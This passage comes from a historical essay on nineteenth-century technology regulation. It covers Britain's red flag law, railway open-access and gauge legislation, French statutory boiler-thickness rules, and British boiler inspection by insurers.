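The red flag law seems unlikely, however, to explain the gap with the United States, because it had stopped applying to cars in 1896 and much of the American lead was recent. American makers built about twelve times as many vehicles as British ones in 1913, after American registrations had risen more than eightfold in six years.

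Germany's experience suggests that an industry can succeed despite a hostile government. German officials thought the railways were good enough and restricted road vehicles. The safety checks on steam vehicles were prohibitively expensive, and the city council in Mainz refused to let a large company run motor cabs. Yet Benz was the largest maker of petrol cars in the world until shortly before 1900, according to Foreman-Peck. Benz could grow this large because German law did not stop anyone from driving its cars in France. British makers could have exported too, as Roots did, but it is harder to develop a car if you can't drive it properly near the factory.

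The United States had no national red flag law, but it also lagged behind France. American firms built only 936 petrol cars in 1900, fewer than De Dion-Bouton built alone, and most American cars ran on steam or electricity. American engineers were still working on problems that Panhard & Levassor had solved in the 1890s. Henry Ford took apart a crashed French car to find out what its valves were made of. Foreman-Peck attributes the delay to a fragmented home market, a 45 per cent tariff, and cheap oil and plentiful water that suited steam cars. If a country could fall several years behind France for reasons like these, Britain's lag is weaker evidence that the red flag law held back its industry than it first appears.

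### Red flag laws in America

Some American states passed similar laws. In 1894 Vermont required anyone in charge of a steam-propelled vehicle on a public road to send a person "of mature age" at least an eighth of a mile (220 yards) ahead, according to VTDigger's *Then again early motor vehicles in Vermont made unfortunate history* (2022). That distance was more than three times the one in the British Act of 1865. At night that person had to carry a red light.

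Wisconsin's *An Act to regulate the propelling of steam engines on highways*, approved in April 1895, was narrower and applied only at night. It required someone to carry a red lantern twenty to thirty rods (110 to 165 yards) in front of the engine, and set a fine of five to fifteen dollars.

The American laws hardly affected the car industry, so America's later success doesn't show that such laws do no harm. Both covered only steam, which exempted petrol cars, whereas the British definition covered every kind of power except animals. Vermont's law would have applied to the steam cars that were popular around 1900, but the state's first car, a Stanley steamer, did not arrive until 1898, and by some accounts the legislature had repealed the law two years earlier. Vermont still had only 373 motor vehicles in 1906, so a manufacturer in Massachusetts or Michigan could ignore its law.

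### What four countries can show

The figures are enough to reject the extreme claims. The Act did not ruin the British industry for good, since Britain was building more vehicles than Germany by 1913. The United States had no national red flag law, yet its makers were not ahead of the French in 1900.

Comparing the four countries can't show how many cars the Act prevented Britain from making or how many years it delayed the industry. The countries also differed in their roads, fuel prices, tariffs, patents and incomes, so there are more possible explanations than countries to compare. The 1913 ranking can even be read as supporting the claim that the Act held the industry back, because Britain and Germany, whose governments had been the most hostile to road vehicles, came last.

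The red flag law seems most likely to have delayed the industry by a few years. The official report *Traffic in Towns* (1963) says, under "The growth of motor traffic", that the Acts prevented the car from taking root "for a few years". The same passage repeats the doubtful story about railway interests.

### The steam carriages of the 1830s

Steam coaches had failed a generation before the first Locomotive Act, and there is much better evidence in their case that rivals used the law against a new machine. In 1831 Sir Charles Dance ran a service between Cheltenham and Gloucester four times a day, using three steam carriages built by the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney. That July, Colonel Torrens told the Commons that there had been no accidents and that the horses on the road were getting used to the carriages (Hansard).

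In the same year Parliament passed more than fifty private bills that put prohibitive tolls on steam carriages. A later Commons committee, quoted in Grace's Guide's *Goldsworthy Gurney*, found that a steam carriage might pay two pounds or more where a horse carriage paid six shillings or less. A speaker in 1834 attributed the tolls to farmers' fear that fewer horses would reduce demand for oats, ruin them and lower rents (Hansard). According to Francis Maceroni, an angry supporter of the carriages, magistrates near Cheltenham also had a long stretch of the road covered with loose gravel a foot deep.

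A Commons committee wanted to suspend the unfavourable tolls for three years, arguing that Parliament would soon know more about what the carriages did to the roads. The Commons passed a relief bill, but the Lords rejected it. Gurney ran out of money by the spring of 1832, and the later committee put his losses at over £200,000. That committee was considering whether to compensate him, so its figure may be too high.

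The tolls do not explain why everyone else gave up on steam carriages too. Evans, a historian of the carriages, cites T. R. Nicholson's finding that the punitive tolls eased within a few years and that many major routes never had a toll problem. Hancock's London service was still running in 1836. Värjö (2009) reports in *Höyryvaunu* that builders had generally abandoned steam carriages by 1840, chiefly because nobody had yet invented reliable enough components.

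The boiler was a particular difficulty because it had to be light and compact yet survive rough roads. *Gurney Drag* (2026) explains that such boilers could not make steam fast enough for sustained running at 12 or 15 miles an hour. One of Gurney's own engines exploded in Glasgow and severely injured two people. Railways avoided much of this trouble because a locomotive on smooth rails could carry a heavier boiler. The Liverpool and Manchester line was already open in 1830. Tolls were probably the main reason Gurney's business failed when it did, but Hancock and the other builders would have struggled against the railways even without tolls.

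## Early railway laws modelled on toll roads and canals

Steam carriages paid tolls to use roads that somebody else owned, and Parliament at first expected railways to work the same way. Under its early railway Acts, a company would lay the rails and collect tolls, and anyone with a waggon and a horse could use the rails, as boat owners used a canal. This arrangement broke down within a few years on the first public railway to use locomotives, which opened in 1825, but Parliament was still writing it into statutes twenty years later.

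### A railway anyone could use

The Stockton and Darlington Railway carried coal from inland pits in County Durham to the River Tees. Its Act, transcribed as *SDR Railway Act 19 April 1821* (2021), let "all Persons" run their own carriages on the line if they paid the toll. Many of its clauses deal with collecting that toll fairly. The company had to put up a marker every quarter-mile so that everyone could agree on distances. Waggon owners had to paint their names in white capitals at least three inches high and give the collector a signed account of each load. Without special permission, waggons could travel only from five in the morning until ten at night in summer and from seven until six in winter.

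The Act protected users by capping the toll at fourpence per ton per mile for most coal and sixpence for general merchandise. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson*, reports an estimate that one horse could pull about ten tons the twelve miles from Darlington down to Stockton. At the full rate, the toll on that much coal would be £2. Parliament left the price of haulage to competition between carriers, except for small parcels.

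The Stockton and Darlington Railway's first Act was reasonable for the line its promoters had in mind. They planned to use only horses, and the Act mentioned neither locomotives nor passengers. An earlier public line, the Surrey Iron Railway, had let anyone run waggons behind horses, mules or donkeys. It stayed open until the late 1830s, although it never made much money. The Stockton and Darlington company later obtained a second Act with a clause permitting "loco-motive or movable engines". According to Grace's Guide, the clause was nearly struck out because officials did not understand it.

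The Liverpool and Manchester company got its first Act in 1826, on the same toll-road model. It needed three more Acts in the next three years, two of them to change its route, according to the titles in the Science Museum Group's *L & M Railway Acts*. Under this system a company had to go back to Parliament even for a fairly small change of plan.

One of the Stockton and Darlington toll caps had an unintended effect. The Act limited the toll on coal for export to a halfpenny per ton per mile, an eighth of the normal rate. According to Smiles, a rival coal owner named Lambton, who shipped from Sunderland, had this clause inserted to keep the railway out of his trade. Smiles says nobody believed the railway could carry coal at that rate without a heavy loss. The company expected to ship about 10,000 tons a year. Within a few years export coal was most of its traffic, and Smiles thought the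 low rate was vital to its success. The Railway Magazine (1925) gives the same account in nearly the same words, so it adds little evidence, but the halfpenny rate is certainly in the Act.

### Why open access failed once trains ran by steam

The first passenger coaches on the line fitted the toll-road model well. The company let its coach to contractors, who paid a toll, and innkeepers at both ends soon started rival services. Horses pulled the coaches at up to ten miles an hour. But the line had a single track, with four passing places per mile. When two coaches met between passing places, the drivers had to argue about who would go back. The loser unhitched his horse, harnessed it to the other end and pulled the coach back to the last passing place, as The Railway Magazine describes. Eventually somebody put up a post midway between passing places, and a driver who had passed it had the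 right to go on.

These quarrels were a nuisance when horses pulled the wagons, but would have been deadly with locomotives. A driver can't steer a train around an obstacle, and often can't stop it within the distance he can see. Boats on a canal can usually pass each other where they meet, and a slow boat only delays the one behind it. On a railway, someone has to decide in advance which train will be on which stretch of line, and every driver has to obey the same signals. This is hard to arrange if anyone has the right to turn up with a train.

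Steam also made it much more expensive to compete. A carrier on the toll-road model needed only a horse and a waggon, but the company's first three locomotives cost several thousand pounds. As the goods trains got longer, the carriers needed engines too. Smiles says open access led to "increasing confusion and difficulty" until the company took over all the traffic. Locomotives replaced horses on its passenger services in 1833.

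The Act had also let the company set traffic rules and waggon specifications that every carrier had to follow. A company that only collects tolls has little reason to misuse such powers, because each carrier it turns away is a lost customer. The powers became much more important once the company ran its own trains, because the other carriers were then its competitors.

By 1839 some carriers were asking railway companies to carry their goods and treat all carriers alike, and no longer asking to run trains themselves. That March the Commons received a petition, summarised in Hansard, from carriers working between London, Birmingham and Manchester. The London and Birmingham Railway had told several of them that it had no means of carrying their goods, although its trains were carrying other carriers' goods.

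Part of the old arrangement survived. Collieries and coal merchants kept using their own waggons on British railways for another century, but the railway companies' engines pulled them.

### The committee of 1839

A few weeks after that petition, Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, moved for a select committee on railways. According to Hansard, he argued that many companies were asking for new powers and the House ought first to find out how they had used the old ones.

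The committee's second report came out in August, and The Spectator's *Regulation of Railways* quoted much of it that October. The committee did not expect competition to protect the public. It conceded that fear of a rival line might restrain a company, but said passengers would have a choice in "few districts". It had evidence that companies could profit from this lack of choice. After the Leeds and Selby company raised its fares, it carried 12,000 fewer passengers over one period and made £1,300 more profit. Two other lines had similar results.

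The committee also would not endorse different companies sharing stations or stretches of track, although Parliament had already allowed this on the lines running south from London. If it had doubts about a few established companies sharing a line, it is unlikely to have wanted to admit every carrier with an engine.

The committee was much less sure what should replace open access. It said this was because railways were new and growing rapidly, and that it did not want to interfere hastily in such large investments. On goods traffic, it thought nobody could tell how best to protect the public until the main lines were more nearly complete, by which time there would be a "practical monopoly". The committee therefore expected to learn what rule was needed at about the time when the companies would be strongest, which is almost exactly the dilemma that Collingridge described a century and a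 half later.

The committee suggested a supervising board of the Board of Trade's two senior ministers and one or two engineer officers. The board would approve company by-laws, hear complaints, settle disputes between connecting lines and have new railways inspected. But the committee wanted more inquiry before formally proposing one. The Spectator found the report unsatisfactory but agreed about the monopoly, complaining that the railway had delivered one of the Spectator's parcels to Liverpool a day late. Parliament adopted parts of the idea in the Act of 1840, which introduced state inspectors.

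Open access nevertheless remained in the statutes. The *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* set out standard clauses for railway companies, and its section 92 entitled "all companies and persons" to use a railway with their own engines and carriages on payment of the toll. This made some sense for companies, because a neighbouring railway had its own trains and staff who could work them safely. For everyone else the right had almost no practical effect, since it was subject to the regulations of the company that owned the line. The clause itself did little harm, but relying on it did, because Parliament had capped tolls in the belief that competition between carriers would make further controls unnecessary.

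### Gladstone's Act of 1844

In 1844 William Gladstone, the future prime minister, chaired another committee on railways while running the Board of Trade. That year the UK Parliament passed the Railway Regulation Act, in which it treated railways as monopolies and tried to control their profits directly. The Act gave the Treasury two powers over new lines and required companies to run a cheap daily train.

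**Revision of fares.** Once a new line was twenty-one years old, the Treasury could cut its fares and charges if its profits had averaged at least 10 per cent of paid-up capital over three years. But the Treasury then had to guarantee the company that 10 per cent. If a line with £1 million of capital was making £120,000 a year, the Treasury could set fares to bring the profit down to £100,000. If the profit then fell to £80,000, taxpayers would owe the shareholders £20,000 a year. The Act required the Treasury to calculate the new fares as if traffic would stay the same, although the committee of 1839 had seen that passenger numbers changed with fares. The Treasury could not revise the fares again for twenty-one years without the company's consent.

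After the same period, the Treasury could buy a line for twenty-five times its average annual profit. A line earning 10 per cent would therefore cost two and a half times what its shareholders had put in. If the line earned less than 10 per cent, the company could ask arbitrators for a higher price on the ground that its prospects were good. The government also needed the company's consent to buy a line while revised fares were in force, so revising fares could block a purchase for two decades.

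Neither power applied to railways that Parliament had authorised before 1844. This was a very large exemption, covering every line then paying dividends of 10 per cent or more, including the Liverpool and Manchester, the London and Birmingham, and the Stockton and Darlington, which was paying 15 per cent. Section 4 weakened the powers further, because the Treasury could not give notice of a revision or purchase until Parliament had passed another Act to provide the money. It also provided that the 1844 Act should not prejudge whether either policy was wise.

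The waiting period had also grown, from the fifteen years proposed in the committee's resolutions (reproduced on The Peel Web) to twenty-one. Turnpike trusts commonly held their rights for twenty-one years, so the final figure may also have been borrowed from the roads, though it may equally have been a concession to the companies.

No government ever revised a fare or bought a line under the Act. The power to revise fares rarely applied, because the new lines seldom earned close to 10 per cent. Between 1845 and 1847 Parliament authorised almost 8,600 miles of railway in a burst of speculation, and promoters abandoned roughly 3,500 of them.

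Britain seriously considered using the purchase power. As the first date for using it approached, Charles Dickens's magazine *All the Year Round* published an article (available on Dickens Journals Online) on whether the country's main highways should remain "an inharmonious system of private roads". A royal commission advised against purchase in 1867. By then the power would have been awkward to use as written, because companies had merged and many new lines were now parts of older systems that the Act did not cover. The state finally took over the railways in 1948 under a different law.

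Companies had to run at least one cheap train each way every weekday, charging no more than a penny a mile and providing seats and protection from the weather. The train had to average twelve miles an hour including stops, and to stop at any station where passengers wanted it. A company that refused could be fined up to £20 a day. This clause covered more companies than the purchase option did, because it also applied to an older company once that company got a new Act extending or amending its powers. Growing companies regularly got such Acts, so Parliament could bring in existing railways without openly changing the terms on which people had invested in them.

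The standard was low even in 1844. Twelve miles an hour was only slightly faster than the horse-drawn coaches on the Stockton and Darlington. In February, six months before the Act passed, an MP described a railway that already carried some of its third-class passengers at fifteen miles an hour for two-thirds of a penny a mile (Hansard). He said the directors did this for profit, and that "money was the object". The seats and the roof were an improvement on other lines, where the poorest passengers had been riding in open waggons.

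Many companies ran only the one required train, at an inconvenient hour and not much above the required speed, and "parliamentary train" became a joke about slow travel. The Board of Trade had some control over this. It had to approve the departure time, and it could waive any condition except the fare if the company offered passengers something better. The Act also exempted the cheap trains' penny fares from passenger tax, which gave companies a reason to run more of them. Third-class travel improved most when companies began to compete for it. The Midland Railway admitted third-class passengers to all its trains in 1872, and Parliament replaced the cheap-train clauses in 1883.

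The cheap-train requirement was the only one of the three measures that changed what railways did. It took effect almost at once, and an official could check compliance with a timetable and a watch. The other two depended on a future government being willing to spend a great deal of money.

### The Gauge Act of 1846

The toll-road model also gave Parliament little reason to consider how one railway would connect with another. A cart can move from one turnpike to the next, but a railway waggon can't run on rails set at a different width. Parliament approved each line separately, and by 1845 Britain had roughly 1,900 miles of narrow-gauge track (four feet eight and a half inches) and about 270 miles of the Great Western's broad gauge (seven feet).

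The government appointed three commissioners: an army engineer, the astronomer George Airy and the mathematician Peter Barlow. They ran trials with engines of both gauges, and the broad gauge did better. They accepted that it was technically superior but recommended abolishing it, because converting the rest of the country to it would cost far too much. They were probably right about the cost, since converting a narrow-gauge line may mean rebuilding its bridges and tunnels, whereas narrow-gauge track fits through those built for broad gauge.

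Parliament did not go as far as the commission. The Act of 1846 made the narrow gauge the rule for new passenger lines in Great Britain but let the Great Western and its allies keep their broad gauge and build more of it in the south-west and Wales. The South Wales Railway was still opening broad-gauge track in 1852 and had to convert it twenty years later. The exemption spared the Great Western an immediate expense but increased the amount of track that railways would eventually have to convert.

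Britain had largely settled on the worse gauge before Parliament passed the Act. A company that picks the same gauge as its neighbours can exchange waggons with them, and each company that does so gives the next one a stronger reason to follow. A gauge with a small early lead can therefore become the standard, even if the other gauge is better.

This had already happened in the east of England, where two connected railways had used a gauge of five feet. A witness quoted in The Spectator in May 1846 explained that the Northern and Eastern had to change because it led into counties that already had the narrow gauge. There was less reason to change the other line, the Eastern Counties, which ran fifty miles through farming country to Colchester and had little to do with other railways. Its managers considered keeping its gauge and adding a third rail on the three and a half miles of track into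 London, so that trains of both gauges could use it. They found that this would not work in the terminus at Shoreditch, so the Eastern Counties changed its gauge too, before any law required it.

Parliament repealed the Act in 1959, but British main lines still use the gauge it prescribed, which also suggests that the law was not what kept the gauge in place. Once trains, platforms and neighbouring lines all fit one gauge, there is little need for a statute to preserve it. In Ireland, where three gauges had been in use, the same Act prescribed five feet three inches, and that width has lasted as well.

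The Act probably made a difference at the edge of the Great Western's territory. Without it, the company might have pushed the broad gauge further into the Midlands and the north, leaving Britain with more places where goods had to be moved between waggons and a larger bill for conversion later. The broad gauge is much less likely to have become the national standard, since it started with only about an eighth of the country's track. The Great Western began converting its own lines in the late 1860s and finished in May 1892, although no law required it to.

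## Boiler dimensions fixed by law in France, inspection by insurers in Britain

Parliament fixed the railway gauge after most companies had already chosen it, but the French government fixed several dimensions of the steam boiler while the country still had very few steam engines. From 1828, French boiler makers had to calculate the thickness of the plates with an official equation. A British factory owner could install almost any boiler, and if engineers inspected it, they worked for a private association or an insurance company.

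### From a ban to a specification

In March 1822 the French interior minister, Corbière, banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling, which in practice kept them out of towns. Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, traces the ban to newspaper reports of explosions abroad. The Paris health council, which usually defended industry, refused to apply it. Anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to the safety valve, so the minister's reasoning applied to every steam engine. High-pressure engines also got two or three times as much work out of the same coal, and burning less coal meant less smoke for the neighbours.

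In July 1822 the council approved a boiler after its owner promised never to run it above two atmospheres (one atmosphere is normal air pressure, about 14.7 pounds per square inch). The prefect of police rejected this arrangement because nobody could watch the stoker all day, and insisted that the boiler be made safe by its construction.

Corbière withdrew the ban and asked the Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1823 a committee that included Laplace and Ampère recommended a second safety valve out of the workers' reach, and metal plates that would melt if the steam got too hot. A British parliamentary committee had already proposed the inaccessible valve for steamboats in 1817, and the Paris health council had suggested melting plates in 1819 after a kind of pressure cooker exploded.

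The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, signed on 29 October 1823, applied to every engine working above two atmospheres. It set up the following system:

1. The owner applied for a permit and declared a working pressure, which the engine could not exceed afterwards.
2. A state engineer supervised a test in which a pump forced water into the boiler at five times the working pressure. If the boiler held, the engineer stamped the working pressure on it.
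3. The boiler had two safety valves, each large enough to release the steam by itself. The stoker could reach one. The other sat under a locked grille, and the owner kept the key.
4. The boiler also had two melting plates. One softened at 10 degrees Celsius above the normal temperature of the steam, and the other, which was twice as wide, at 20 degrees above it.
5. The boiler stood in a room at least 27 times its own volume, with light window frames that opened outwards. A wall a metre thick separated it from the neighbours, and nobody could live or work above it.
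6. An engineer came back at least once a year and could press for the removal of a boiler that had become dangerous.

The melting plates worked because steam in a boiler has a definite temperature at each pressure. According to the table in the *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*, steam at five atmospheres is at 154 degrees. The plates on a five-atmosphere boiler therefore softened at 164 and 174 degrees, or at roughly six and a half and eight atmospheres, far below the test pressure of 25. Once a plate melted, the engine could not run until someone replaced it, so an owner who let the stoker overload the valves would lose working time.

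The same instruction made the official stamp hard to forge. It was a copper disc from the Paris mint, held on by three screws. The engineer had the screw heads filed flat and then punched a fleur-de-lis over each one, wider than the head, so that nobody could move the disc to another boiler without spoiling the mark.

The government issued these rules before it knew how to apply them. Almost nineteen months after the ordinance, the head of the roads and mines service explained in the *Circulaire, du 19 mai 1825, à MM. les Préfets des départemens* that the instruction on tests and melting plates had had to wait for exact and repeated experiments on serious scientific questions. In July 1828 officials were still waiting for experiments on how large a safety valve should be, although the ordinance had required valves of sufficient size for nearly five years.

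The rule was therefore premature in that the regulator knew too little, but it also prompted research. The Academy's physicists ran a glass tube 20 metres up the tower of a Paris school to measure steam pressure at up to 24 atmospheres without relying on a spring gauge. Fressoz argues that the need for a standard drew leading French physicists into studying the steam engine, including how to make it more efficient.

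### The thickness formula

In May 1828 the government issued a new ordinance that cut the test to three times the working pressure for wrought iron and rolled copper, and kept the factor of five for cast iron. Most wrought-iron boilers then in use were too thin for the fivefold test, which could strain and weaken the metal without visibly breaking it. The ordinance also counted only the pressure above that of the surrounding air. Together, these changes lowered the test pressure for a wrought-iron boiler meant for five atmospheres from 25 atmospheres to 12.

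Officials worried that makers would take the easier test as permission to use thinner plates. To prevent this, they published a formula for the minimum thickness that July:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the boiler's internal diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts one from n because the outside air presses back with one atmosphere. It multiplies the resulting pressure by the diameter because the stress in a cylindrical shell rises with both. The extra three millimetres presumably allowed for corrosion and wear.

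A boiler 100 centimetres across that worked at five atmospheres needed plate 10.2 millimetres thick (0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3). For a tube 10 centimetres across at the same pressure, the formula gives 3.7 millimetres. The table shows the thickness in millimetres for several sizes.

| Diameter | 3 atmospheres | 5 atmospheres | 8 atmospheres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 50 cm | 4.8 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
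| 100 cm | 6.6 | 10.2 | 15.6 |
| 150 cm | 8.4 | 13.8 | 21.9 |

The instructions also limited plates to 14 millimetres, because fire damaged thicker ones. Since the rules required thicker plates for wider boilers, this also limited a boiler's width at a given pressure. At eight atmospheres, the widest boiler a maker could get approved was about 87 centimetres across, and a wider one could be stamped only for a lower pressure. A typical Mississippi steamboat boiler, 42 inches wide and made of quarter-inch iron, would have needed plates 16 millimetres thick to run at 100 pounds per square inch. That was two and a half times the thickness of its actual plates and above the French limit, so a French engineer could not have stamped it for that pressure.

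According to Fressoz, the French thicknesses were based on a safety factor of ten, so a new boiler should have been able to withstand ten times its working pressure. Engineers in Manchester recommended a factor of five in the 1850s. The French margin was so large partly because the mines service refused to recognise commercial grades of iron. Plates varied greatly in quality, so a single formula had to be safe for the bad ones. Boiler makers were outraged at the waste of metal. But officials thought the plates already in use were about thick enough for the new test, so the formula may have changed practice less than the complaints suggest.

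More seriously, the formula suited only one kind of boiler, a plain cylinder with rounded ends, which officials called the only suitable shape for high pressure. In the Cornish boiler, and in the Lancashire boiler that William Fairbairn helped to patent in 1844, the fire burns in tubes inside the shell, which has to be wide to hold them. At five atmospheres, a shell two metres across would have needed plate 17.4 millimetres thick, well over the legal maximum, even though the furnace was no longer directly against that plate.

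The formula also left out the part of these boilers most likely to fail. Steam stretches the outer shell but squeezes a fire tube from all sides, so the tube gives way by collapsing. Fairbairn's experiments in the late 1850s showed that the tubes were often only a third as strong as the shell, and that longer tubes were weaker. A rule based only on diameter and pressure could not account for length. Fairbairn's remedy was to fit stiff iron rings around the tube at intervals, which strengthened it far more than a slightly thicker shell would have.

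### Did the formula lead to the water-tube boiler?

After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside many narrow tubes. Fressoz thinks the thickness rule played an important part in this, because it made wide boilers so heavy. Belleville advertised the design as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy chose it for its cruisers.

The arithmetic gives this some support. The important quantity in a boiler is the amount of metal between the fire and the water. At five atmospheres, a square metre of plate for the 100-centimetre boiler weighed about 80 kilograms, compared with about 29 kilograms for the same area of 10-centimetre tube.

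But the legal advantage was probably smaller than these figures imply. The instructions of 1828 excluded the water tubes that French boilers already had in the fire, on the grounds that makers always gave them much thicker walls than their width required. The instructions also set a minimum wall thickness of about 4.5 millimetres for high-pressure boilers. And with or without a thickness rule, a narrow tube can have thinner walls than a wide shell because the stress in it is lower. Fairbairn, who had no thickness rule to follow, patented a boiler in 1870 that replaced one wide shell with several narrow ones so that it could carry higher pressure. The French formula may have led engineers to build water-tube boilers sooner, but they had good reasons to build them anyway.

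### Objections, evasion and the decree of 1865

The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse, an influential manufacturers' society in Alsace, refused to apply the rules of 1828 strictly, because it thought them dangerous. With the second valve locked, nobody could check whether its disc had stuck to the boiler. The government had anticipated the problem, and its instructions of 1824 advised the owner to look at the locked valve every day. But this relied on the owner being conscientious, which the lock was meant to make unnecessary.

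Engine operators also disliked the valves and melting plates, which they said took control away from the people standing next to the boiler. One steamboat mechanic complained that his captain had made him carry out manoeuvres he knew were dangerous. He wanted the right to refuse such orders, which the devices did not give him.

A manual published by the École centrale in 1830 argued that most accidents came from poor maintenance, but that the law still protected an owner who had complied with the official standard. The annual visit did little to correct this. Fressoz reports that French mining engineers examined boilers only from the outside and mostly checked that the required devices were present. Corrosion on the inside of the plates could go unnoticed for years, which was one reason for making them so thick.

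Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 only four of the 20 boilers in the département of Haut-Rhin had melting plates, although the ordinance had required them since 1823. According to Fressoz, breaches were so common that judges did not consider a breach enough to convict.

Fressoz also argues that the standard encouraged inspectors to blame workers. If an official had certified a boiler as safe, an explosion reflected badly on the official unless someone had misused the boiler. French mining engineers attributed about a third of explosions to workers' mistakes, and British inspectors about a tenth. This gives the argument some support, but the French engineers blamed the other two-thirds on bad construction or maintenance, which reflected just as badly on them.

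There is only weak evidence for the claim, which French industrialists were making by the 1860s, that the thickness rule had slowed the country's industrialisation. At a government inquiry in 1860, before France's free trade agreement with Britain, French boiler makers said that their British rivals could undercut them by 30 to 40 per cent. Fressoz points out that they blamed the price of coal and metal and the larger, better-equipped British workshops, and did not mention the safety rules. French manufacturers had also adopted high-pressure engines sooner than British manufacturers, because coal cost them more.

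The complaint that persuaded the government was that a maker who bought better iron could not use less of it, so the rule removed much of the reward for improving the metal. A decree of January 1865 abolished the thickness requirement and the annual visit by state engineers, and kept only the second safety valve and a water-level indicator. Mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, began to replace it in British boilers that year. Under the old formula, a French maker would have had to make a steel boiler as thick as an iron one.

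The thickness rule lasted 37 years, even though the government could have changed it by decree at any time. The government had corrected the pressure test in less than five years, when existing boilers could not pass it. The power to change rules by decree allowed quick corrections but did not ensure them, and requiring boiler walls to be thicker than necessary caused no accidents that would have forced officials to reconsider the rule.

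France then moved towards the British system. Manufacturers in Alsace founded an inspection association on the Manchester model, and owners elsewhere set up others. A decree of 1880 required boilers to be inspected inside and out every year, but did not specify who had to inspect them.

### The Manchester association and the insurers

Boiler explosions became a serious problem in Britain as the number of high-pressure boilers grew. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. Better recording explains part of the increase, but boilers still killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, compared with 244 passengers killed in railway accidents.

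Careless operation was common. Some users put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Robert Baker, a factory inspector, doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure at which his boiler worked. He also knew of a 12-year-old boy who had been in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Baker could do nothing about it because the Factory Acts did not cover boilers.

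In 1817 a parliamentary committee recommended inspecting the boilers of passenger steamships, but the state employed no engineers who could do the work, and Parliament rejected a bill to set standards. No inspection system covered factory boilers. The only official inquiry after an explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died. Juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death. When jurors near Oxford asked for a scientific investigation in 1869, the coroner told them that he had no authority to pay for one.

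Fairbairn gave evidence at many of these inquests. In 1851 he suggested regular inspection by an association under local or central government. By 1853 he had decided that boiler owners should run the association. He recruited members around Manchester during 1854, and in January 1855 they formally set up the body later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association. One of its purposes, in Fairbairn's words, was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

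Members paid the association £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. In return, an engineer visited several times a year, reported defects and advised on saving coal, but the association could not order repairs. It also investigated explosions around the country, including those of boilers it had never inspected, and explained the causes to members in monthly reports. Its engineers argued that boilers burst for ordinary reasons, such as corroded plates or a weak fire tube, while owners and makers still blamed electricity, mysterious gases or the stoker.

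The association refused to insure boilers because its committee thought that insurance would make owners careless. It lost customers as a result. Fressoz writes that its chief engineer left in 1859 to help found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which insured more than 10,000 boilers by 1865, while the association never reached 2,000 in that decade. In 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee its members against losses.

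The insurers were mainly inspection businesses. Of the 20 shillings a year that the Steam Boiler Insurance Company charged for each boiler, 17 paid for inspection and three for insurance. Its engineers made five visits a year, including one to examine the inside of the boiler. They tracked corrosion between visits and proposed repairs. The company charged more for older boilers.

The small insurance element makes sense given the sums at stake. Bartrip mentions policies for as little as £100, which owners took out mainly to get cheap inspection. If two boilers in 10,000 exploded each year, a £100 policy would cost the insurer about fivepence a year on average. With so little money at risk, some companies did not always bother to inspect, so competition between insurers was not enough by itself to guarantee careful work.

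Insurers also had little power over their customers. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the company could only refuse to renew a policy, and that some of the boilers it had refused to insure had kept running, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners would not stop production long enough for an internal examination.

### The Boiler Explosions Act 1882

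In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill to let the Board of Trade register, inspect and test every boiler in the country. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the Board's president that the necessary regulations would "most severely interfere with progressive improvements" in boilers, the familiar argument that the technology was still changing too quickly. A rule like the French formula could have had that effect, but the bill left the rules to the Board, which could have changed them. Hiller proposed instead that the government recommend that owners use companies like his. The insurers lobbied MPs, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it without a debate.

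A select committee considered compulsory boiler inspection in 1870 and 1871. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, and nine members represented Lancashire constituencies. The select committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for their boilers once an official had approved them. It wanted owners to have to prove, after an explosion, that the cause had been beyond their control, but Parliament did not enact this either.

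From 1875 the Trades Union Congress called for the state to examine and certify the people in charge of boilers, because its delegates thought that misuse caused most explosions. The unions said employers opposed this because certified workers would cost more, and insurers opposed it because they would sell fewer policies.

The Manchester association had meanwhile come to favour state intervention. Owners who were not members kept running dangerous boilers, and about fifty a year exploded. In the mid-1870s the association asked the Home Secretary to have a competent tribunal investigate every explosion and prosecute those responsible. Its president, the cotton manufacturer Hugh Mason, introduced the bill that became the Boiler Explosions Act 1882.

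The Act required users to notify the Board of Trade of an explosion and let the Board order an inquiry. It made no provision for inspecting boilers or certifying the people who ran them. The railway Act of 1840 also required reports, but railway inspectors could examine a line before an accident as well. Bartrip thinks little of the boiler Act because the Board was already investigating some explosions and its annual reports rarely contained general lessons.

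Most of the fall in explosions came before the Act, so the Act can't have caused it. Britain had 66 explosions and 82 deaths in 1870, and 36 explosions and 40 deaths in 1881. An Act of 1890 extended the inquiries to boilers in homes, mines and ships, but factory boilers had no safety rules until 1902.

### Comparing the results

According to Fressoz, about six in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain in the 1860s, compared with about two in every 10,000 of the British boilers that insurers inspected. Fairbairn wrote in 1863 that the association had looked after an average of 1,600 boilers for eight years and had three explosions, which works out at a similar rate of 2.3 a year per 10,000.

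Britain's explosion rate for the 1860s depends heavily on the number of boilers, which nobody had counted. Insurers estimated 80,000 to 90,000, while witnesses before the committee of 1870 gave figures from 100,000 to 200,000. The 483 explosions of that decade come to 6.0 a year per 10,000 boilers if there were 80,000, but only 2.4 if there were 200,000. If the highest estimate is right, British boilers were much safer than French ones, and insured boilers were hardly safer than uninsured ones.

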